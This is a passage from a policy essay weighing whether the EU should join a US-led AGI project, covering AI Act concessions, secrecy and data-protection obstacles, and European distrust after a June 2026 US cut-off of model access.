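On this view, the rules that matter most to an AGI developer are easy to follow and adjust. The leading American laboratories have signed the Code, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A project that already met that standard would need only small concessions, such as longer deadlines or permission to submit American test results, and the EU could grant those without affecting anyone's rights.

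A plausible trade would give European founders real votes on deployment in return for a lighter role for the AI Office. Europe would see the project as a member rather than as an outside regulator, which might be worth more.

The argument's weakness is that nobody has shown that the EU ever traded away a provision of the AI Act. If compliance costs so little, Washington also has little reason to offer Europe a vote in return for relief from the Act. Small concessions could make it easier to reach a deal that both sides already wanted, but they would probably not gain Europe much influence.

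### The case for a dealbreaker

Secrecy is the most likely cause of a breakdown, because a project that sold its model in Europe would have to answer the AI Office's questions about its research. According to EUalive, the American officials behind Pax Silica already speak of "philosophical differences" with Brussels over AI regulation. A government with those views might object to European supervision in principle, even if it involved little paperwork.

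Data protection could be just as hard, because the EU cannot waive Charter rights and Congress would probably have to give Europeans new rights in American courts.

Neither problem has to end the talks. The project could leave out European health records, which would make it less useful for medicine but would not stop it. The EU and the US have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so in principle the AI Office could appoint a few inspectors with security clearance. The project could also delay European sales. The differences would therefore be a dealbreaker only if the American government insisted on selling in Europe while refusing to answer questions there, or if it would not join without the data. The first is quite possible under the current administration.

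### The case that trust and control matter more

The June 2026 ban was unrelated to the AI Act, and European users would have lost access to the models even if the EU had already repealed all its digital laws. In August, the responsible Dutch state secretary confirmed to parliament that the loss of access resulted solely from a domestic American decision, over which Europe had no say and no right of appeal (Aerdts 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*).

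European politicians responded by asking for access and capacity. Four days after the order, two Dutch members of parliament proposed a motion stating that the availability of AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions (Klos and Dassen, 2026, *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*). They wanted the government to help lead a European effort to create the conditions for frontier models. In September, France and the Netherlands, which had disagreed over Pax Silica only months before, jointly called for more European action on developing such models and gaining access to them (Government of the Netherlands, 2026, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*).

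The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration during the ban despite the distrust, but signing required it to give up almost nothing. Europe would have to put money into an AGI project, and perhaps give up its freedom to train frontier models, before the project delivered anything.

Distrust does not always count against joining, because a customer can lose access too. In the invented example, a 40 percent chance of a cut-off would also lower the value of Europe's alternative if that alternative relied on American models. Europe would then have good reason to join a project that gave it part of the weights and European-run data centres, but to refuse one that offered only a minority vote. Because the decision would depend on control over the technology, this argument is the most convincing of the three for a governing member. It is weaker for a supplier or a host, which needs much less trust if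 the customer pays on time.

Regulation still matters because the AI Office's right to ask questions is one of the few forms of control that Europe already has. The less European governments trust Washington, the more reluctant they would be to give that right up. They might waive reporting duties for little in return when relations are good, but they would have demanded much more in the week after 12 June.
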